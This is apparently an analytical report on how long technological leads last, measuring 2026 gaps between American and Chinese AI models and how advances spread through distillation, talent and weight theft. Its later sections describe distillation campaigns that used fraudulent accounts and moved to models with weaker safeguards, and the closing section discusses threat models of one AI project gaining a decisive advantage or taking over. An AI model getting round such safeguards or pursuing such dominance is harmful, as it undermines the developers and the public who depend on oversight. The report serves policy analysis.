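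| Chinese EUV machines | Very many | Very low | Poor | None yet | Moderate | No commercial machine by late 2026 |

How fast the leading technology improves does not distinguish the gaps that lasted from those that closed. Memory chips improved very quickly and Samsung still caught up, while the F-22 has been in service since 2005 and China still took many years to approach it. Rapid improvement did hurt Soviet computer makers, who copied each IBM generation after it appeared. Samsung did better because it learned to develop the next generation itself.

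Whether a gap lasts may depend more on the damage a mistake does than on the precision the technology requires. Memory chips require extreme precision, yet rivals have caught up in making them. A chipmaker can test its chips, throw away the bad ones and sell the rest while it learns. But a fighter engine that fails may kill the pilot, and a flaw in a lithography machine can ruin every wafer that passes through it.

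Access to suppliers and customers is the explanation that best fits these cases. Samsung could buy production machines from the same companies that supplied its rivals. Chinese solar companies bought foreign equipment and sold panels to Europe, and the income from each generation of panels helped pay for the next. By contrast, ASML developed its EUV machines in close cooperation with the chipmakers that would use them. Chinese chipmakers have long preferred ASML's machines to domestic ones, so Chinese lithography companies have had few chances to find and fix problems in a working factory.

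Export controls have partly changed this. They cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic equipment. The memory-chip maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Since the end of 2025, China has required at least half of the equipment for new chipmaking capacity to be domestic. Refusing to sell may therefore slow a leader's rivals at first but later help them get the practice they need.

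Chinese suppliers of machines for etching wafers and depositing thin films had won more than 40% of their home market by 2025, while Chinese lithography suppliers had 18%, according to Tom's Hardware. All of them had the same government and many of the same customers, so lithography itself was apparently harder to copy, for reasons such as the complexity of the machines and the small number of companies that can supply the optics. But these market shares don't measure how close the Chinese machines are to the best in the world.

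Seven cases are far too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. The most complex technologies also have the fewest suppliers and often the fewest customers. Governments restrict exports of technologies they expect to be hard to replace, so poor access to suppliers may be partly a result of complexity rather than a separate cause. The cases are also famous successes and failures, so anyone rating them already knows how they turned out. Access alone does not explain the gap in jet engines, because China took decades to make a reliable fighter engine even though most of the world's major jet-engine makers had set up operations there.

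## How far behind the leaders are the followers in AI?

China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines limits the computing power available to its AI developers. Even so, most measurements from 2026 put their best models two to eight months behind the best American ones.

Evaluators usually compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The leading closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so this roughly compares the two countries. The match isn't exact, because Amazon and Meta have also released open-weight models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

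### Epoch AI's index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months and about seven points behind the leaders. In May 2026, it estimated that they had been on average four months and about eight points behind since the start of that year.

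The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the leaders on Epoch's scores when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had fallen just short in October with 150.2. The best closed model at the time of Kimi K2.6's release, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about six points more. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and the gap grew to almost eight points.

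These scores are uncertain, with Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 running from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 would have passed the bottom of that range eight months earlier, while a score at the top would have put Kimi K2.6 ahead of every closed model then available. The lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, because an error in the test results would probably shift several models' scores in the same direction.

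To allow for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher in its main estimate, the average lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. That two-month difference is larger than the rise in the lag from three months to four, so the rise is weak evidence that the followers fell further behind.

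*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures and uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These lags have no clear trend.

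A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The average lag across all days, which Epoch uses, will therefore tend to be longer than the average across release days.

### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a longer lag. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

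CAISI treats models as if they were students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability *p* that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 200 points on its scale roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

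DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI, an American agency, may have had its own interest in the result, but it had less room to pick favourable tests because it had committed to its tests in advance. Some of CAISI's tests also used questions that are not public.

The same disagreement arose over GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

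### Computer security

The lag matters especially in computer security, because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks for the models to attack. It found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months.

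The result for simulated attacks is less certain, because UK AISI tested models on only a few networks. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall partway through an attack because it can't keep to a long plan.

UK AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had brought unusually large advances in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match the best closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models were able to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and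 Kimi K3 never was. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a computer security version of Epoch's index to estimate the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, while the newest closed models had reached 171.

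Barry's figure is GLM-5.3's lag in October, not at its release. The model was available by 21 August, and the closed models just above it date from April, so it was less than five months behind when it came out. It is dangerous even though it is behind. In an Epoch test, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

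### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4 months |
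| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Overall | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Overall | 6 months |

A model can be ahead on one test and far behind on another. Kimi K3, which struggled to attack software, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The older Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a mathematics competition when CAISI tested it in late 2025, slightly more than GPT-5. But it scored only 40% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

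Easy tests also hide differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored about 96% or higher on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, so the scores could reveal little of GPT-5.5's advantage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake.

Developers may also tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, so it thinks its own estimates may understate the lag. CAISI's software tests seem to fit this explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on a public test (74% against 79%) but by 16 on a private one (44% against 60%).

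But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. With only two tests, we can't tell whether OpenAI tuned its model too or the private test is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly.

Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was only about a month further behind at release than Kimi K3, by Raschka's measure. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. The claim about DeepSeek-R1 is surely exaggerated, but an index may not show when a model becomes good enough to use. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

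The followers' models are cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far. A user with a simple task and a small budget may not mind that a model is seven months behind.

### The time followers still need

All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which can be quite different from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Moonshot's models gained six points on Epoch's index between November 2025 and April 2026, a little over a point a month. At that pace, Moonshot would have needed about seven months to close the almost eight-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, even though Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind by the measure used above.

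Moonshot apparently caught up much faster, in about three months. Raschka put Kimi K3's lag at 95 days. If Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July as planned, Kimi K3 matched the best closed model of about 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. The comparison is rough because Raschka used a different index, but it shows how badly a forecast based on a follower's past pace can fail.

A follower can also stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap between their scores grows. The highest score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November. The highest score had therefore risen by about 2.2 points a month since April. At that pace, a follower four months behind would trail by about nine points,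 compared with four or five at the earlier pace.

### Unreleased models

Published lags usually start when the leader releases a model, but the leader had the model before then. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The published lag is four months, but the true lag is six. Published lags are too short whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

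Leaders probably hold their models back for longer than followers do. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, almost four months later. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. A follower has less reason to wait, since its model will attract less interest once better models are out.

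Nobody outside the companies knows how large this correction should be. If leaders typically held their models back four months longer than followers did, Epoch's estimate of the average lag for early 2026 would double to eight months. A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research, which may help it stay ahead.

### The leading laboratories

The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to most of their followers. On 20 April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within three points of one another on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6 was more than three points below the lowest of them. Google overtook OpenAI in February, and OpenAI regained the lead two weeks later.

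Google then fell behind but recovered quickly. Its best score was 157 in early September, according to Mantell and Stewart, and rose to 166 in October with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for the lead at 169. Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored 166, had come out six weeks before Gemini 4 Argon's public release.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Claude Fable 5.1, three weeks after Gemini 4 Argon came out. That would make Moonshot almost as close to the frontier as Google. But the measure combines two indexes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might do worse on private tests, as earlier Chinese models did.

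The leaders' unreleased models also seem to be close in capability. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used an internal model to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the main algorithm without human input on 16 October, so the model could not have learned it from OpenAI's published proof.

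The ten days between these dates suggest that neither company was a year ahead, since a company with that lead would probably have solved such a famous problem long before the other. They don't measure the lag exactly, because OpenAI's model may have found its proof well before the release. The models may also differ in capability even though both solved the problem, since one may have solved it much more easily. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that once the result was public, researchers needed only days to post simpler proofs.

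## How do advances in AI reach rival developers?

Mathematicians could simplify the published proofs within days because a proof contains everything they need to build on it. An AI model is harder to build on, since its quality depends on research methods, training data, computing power and its developers' experience. These reach rivals by different routes.

### Papers and open weights

Rivals learn methods from published papers. In 2017, Google's *Attention Is All You Need* described the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used that design to build its GPT models. The leading companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, partly for competitive reasons.

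Other developers can take a finished open-weight model and train it further without paying for the original training. But the weights are billions of numbers from which developers can learn little about the data and experiments behind the model, so having them isn't enough to know how to build the next one. The best open-weight models are also behind the frontier, so they mostly help weaker developers catch up with the followers and do less to help the followers catch up with the leaders.

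### Independent rediscovery

Developers can also work out a method for themselves, which is easier once a rival has shown that it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good answers) but withheld the details. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later and published its method.

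Knowing OpenAI's general approach probably saved DeepSeek from some dead ends, as spies' reports had done for Soviet bomb designers. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately when *Nature* published its R1 paper in 2025, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from those models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of R1 DeepSeek rediscovered and how much it copied.

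### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who move to a rival developer bring tacit knowledge, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released its first Claude model in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The founders already knew a great deal about training large models, but they still had to raise money for computing power and write their own code.

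California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees who leave aren't allowed to take code or documents, but they can take what they remember, as Samuel Slater did.

Researchers moving from American laboratories probably explain less of China's progress. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

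### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer starts with a model that has learned language and general knowledge from a huge amount of text. The developer then writes tasks that require the skill it wants the model to learn, sends them to the stronger model (the *teacher*) and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers, for example by running code to see whether it works.

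Finally, the developer trains its own model (the *student*) to produce the remaining answers. The student predicts each answer one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the task, *yₜ* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token given the task and the earlier tokens. A token that the student assigned a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it assigned 90% adds 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar tasks as the teacher would.

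The teacher model's reasoning is often more useful than its final answers, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. A developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy the leader's model's behaviour but not the research behind it. The answers don't show what data the leader used, which experiments failed or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together. East German engineers had a similar problem when they could see a chip's circuit but not the process that made it.

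The student's developer also needs a good model to start with. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks the training examples did not cover.

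Distillation uses much less data than the original training. If a developer collects 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, it has 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. The developer still needs the computing power to train on the other 99.8%, unless it starts from an open-weight model.

### The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models

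In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. They concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

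Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese developers. One of them, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
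| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most. Some of the exchanges also weren't distillation in the strict sense. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. Using a leader's model for research in this way could help a follower even if it never trained on the model's answers.

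Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said American accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law. Anthropic's critics point out that the company had itself faced lawsuits over its training data and had paid $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, 2026).

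Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. But some Chinese developers have published papers about distilling American models, which is evidence independent of Anthropic.

Chinese researchers have used the outputs of American AI models to train Chinese ones, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. An earlier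 Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, as Chinese officials pointed out to American officials in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic do, however, restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

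### How much distillation has helped

Nobody has established how much of China's catching up is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Experiments show that distillation can work very well. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on answers from the much larger R1. Anthropic also reports large gains in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures.

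These results don't settle the argument, because DeepSeek was improving a small model with help from a large one, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai want to build large models that rival the teacher model. To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical frontier models, one with outputs from American models and one without, and no company has published such a comparison.

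According to Anthropic, Z.ai ran a campaign before GLM-5.3's release to extract computer security skills from another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 turned out to be unusually good at computer security, which fits the American official's view. But Z.ai had also built its own training tasks from public records of software flaws, and the model might have done nearly as well with those alone.

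Heavy reliance on distillation could also leave a follower permanently behind. The Shanghai researchers warned that it might stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs, as Soviet engineers waited for IBM's next computer. A follower also can't distil a model until it has access to that model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not released to the public.

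### Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model at once. When Chinese hackers stole designs for American stealth fighters, China still had to develop the engines and build the aircraft, but a country that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips. It would fall behind again when the leader produced a better model, unless it stole that one too or had learned to improve the first.

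*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a laboratory could probably stop. A laboratory at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professionals who make a limited effort. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 adds routine operations by leading intelligence agencies. Only a laboratory at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching level 5 would take years and probably require government help.

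A laboratory at level 3 could therefore protect its lead from other companies but not from a determined government. Security matters most when the lead is large, since a rival three months behind gains much less from a theft than one two years behind.

### What rivals can't copy as easily

Any number of developers can use the same method or set of weights, but each needs its own chips, buildings and electricity, or has to rent someone else's. Developers need chips for the experiments before a large training run, for the run itself and for serving customers afterwards. China lacks advanced lithography machines, which makes it hard for the country to replace American chips with its own.

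Running large experiments also takes practice. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers who have dealt with many such failures lose less time to the next one. They can pass on some of this experience in papers, as Meta's did, but a team with few chips has little chance to practise.

A shortage of computing power limits distillation too. Anthropic argues that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But Reuters' sources pointed out that a follower short of chips can have an American model work out the answer to a hard problem once, then reuse that answer many times. Both claims can be true, since distillation reduces a follower's need for computing power without eliminating it.

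### The November 2026 restrictions

Chinese developers have got round the shortage partly by renting American chips in other countries. The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the United States began to restrict such rentals. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits (BIS, 2026).

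Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

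The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. On 750 similar chips, the same run would take about five months, not counting any earlier experiments. Developers could therefore still train smaller models under the limit, but training a much larger one would be very slow.

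American policy has not been consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to sell China the Nvidia H200, a more capable chip than the H100, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new rule could matter much less if China gets many chips through such sales.

### Measures against distillation

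American laboratories have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic blocks requests that look like distillation, requires some customers to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Z.ai eventually gave up trying to extract computer security skills from Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model.

But Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and another company's best model, because it thought these had weaker safeguards. Moonshot has similarly turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to Reuters' sources in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. One company's safeguards may therefore achieve little unless its closest competitors have equally good ones.

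In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Tom Uren doubts that the American government can do much about distillation. He describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. Because its customers include students, programmers and hobbyists, the market would survive even if every laboratory stopped distilling. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Uren thinks a complete ban on access would work, but only by keeping everyone else from using the models as well.

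### An early test of whether a lead can be protected

The first signs are that the measures have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Constantin writes that this would delay Kimi K4 to around mid-2027.

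A delay of that length would leave Moonshot much further behind. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when it came out on 4 November. If the company released nothing better before July 2027, its best model would then be about ten months behind.

So far, the evidence is a missed deadline and some forecasts from anonymous sources. AI companies often miss deadlines, and the chip rule came into force too late to explain much of Z.ai's delay. Both companies are also adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that uses Chinese chips. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the chip shortage may have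 pushed Z.ai towards a more efficient method that it can keep using.

Models released after the 90-day period ends will provide better evidence. If the best Chinese models of late 2027 are a year or more behind at release on tests with private questions (compared with two to eight months in 2026), that would suggest a leader can protect its lead. If Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 match American models only three or four months older, the restrictions will have achieved little, even if both models are released late.

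A longer lag would not by itself show which measure worked, because the safeguards and the chip rule came so close together. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai might help. Moonshot depends more on chips rented abroad, so the chip rule should hurt it more, while better safeguards should hurt both companies. If only Moonshot falls behind, the shortage of computing power is the more likely cause.

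## When does a lead grow faster than rivals can copy it?

Chip controls and safeguards against distillation protect a lead by slowing followers down. A lead can also last because it makes the leader faster. If AI models help build their successors, the company with the best model can improve faster, and rivals have to learn faster just to avoid falling further behind.

### One project or many

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts and their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" is a nickname for this kind of rapid self-improvement.

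Yudkowsky expected one project to widen its lead over the others. An AI good enough at AI research could redesign itself, and the improved version could find further improvements. The project would make most of these discoveries itself, so it would not depend on the rest of the world, and rivals might not have time to copy them.

Hanson expected innovations to spread because he thought intelligence depended on many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, too many for one project to produce more than a small share. Developers would buy, copy and build on one another's work, and a project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind those that traded.

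Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how much of AI's progress one project could produce by itself. So far, events fit Hanson's view better. Google published the transformer, the whole industry adopted it, and several companies now have models of similar ability. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that could do AI research without much human help, and AI still leads only part of that research.

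### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead would sometimes have been enough to conquer the world in that era, so a lead of 3 years should be enough if progress is 10 times as fast, or 0.3 years if it is 100 times as fast. He put the chance that some project could take over in such a future at 30% or more.

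Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and its closest rival has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,050, even though other people discovered most of them. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage will grow.

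A lead can grow faster than rivals copy it only if the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions would be much the same. He thought investors or a government could support a project for about five years without making it sell its discoveries. Britain had failed to keep its industrial secrets, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than a single AI project.

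In his scenario, leaks and spying cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months. Six months would be worth 5 to 50 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so it would match his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw, which was that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a field produces 100 useful ideas a year, a project with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

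He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks a lot.

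A general acceleration therefore doesn't bring the leader closer to dominance. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead needed for dominance may fall from 30 years to three, but an existing three-year lead will also shrink to less than four months, which is still only a tenth of what the leader needs.

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. The 30% figure is a guess, but his argument now depends on the leader producing a large share of all progress itself, the point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed.

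### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Companies pay to use each other's private technology, so one that refused to sell its own would have less money to spend on computing power and its competitors' inventions. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

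A reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that an AI project that spends a billion dollars a year makes up about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest of the world. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output starts almost 15 doublings ahead of that project.

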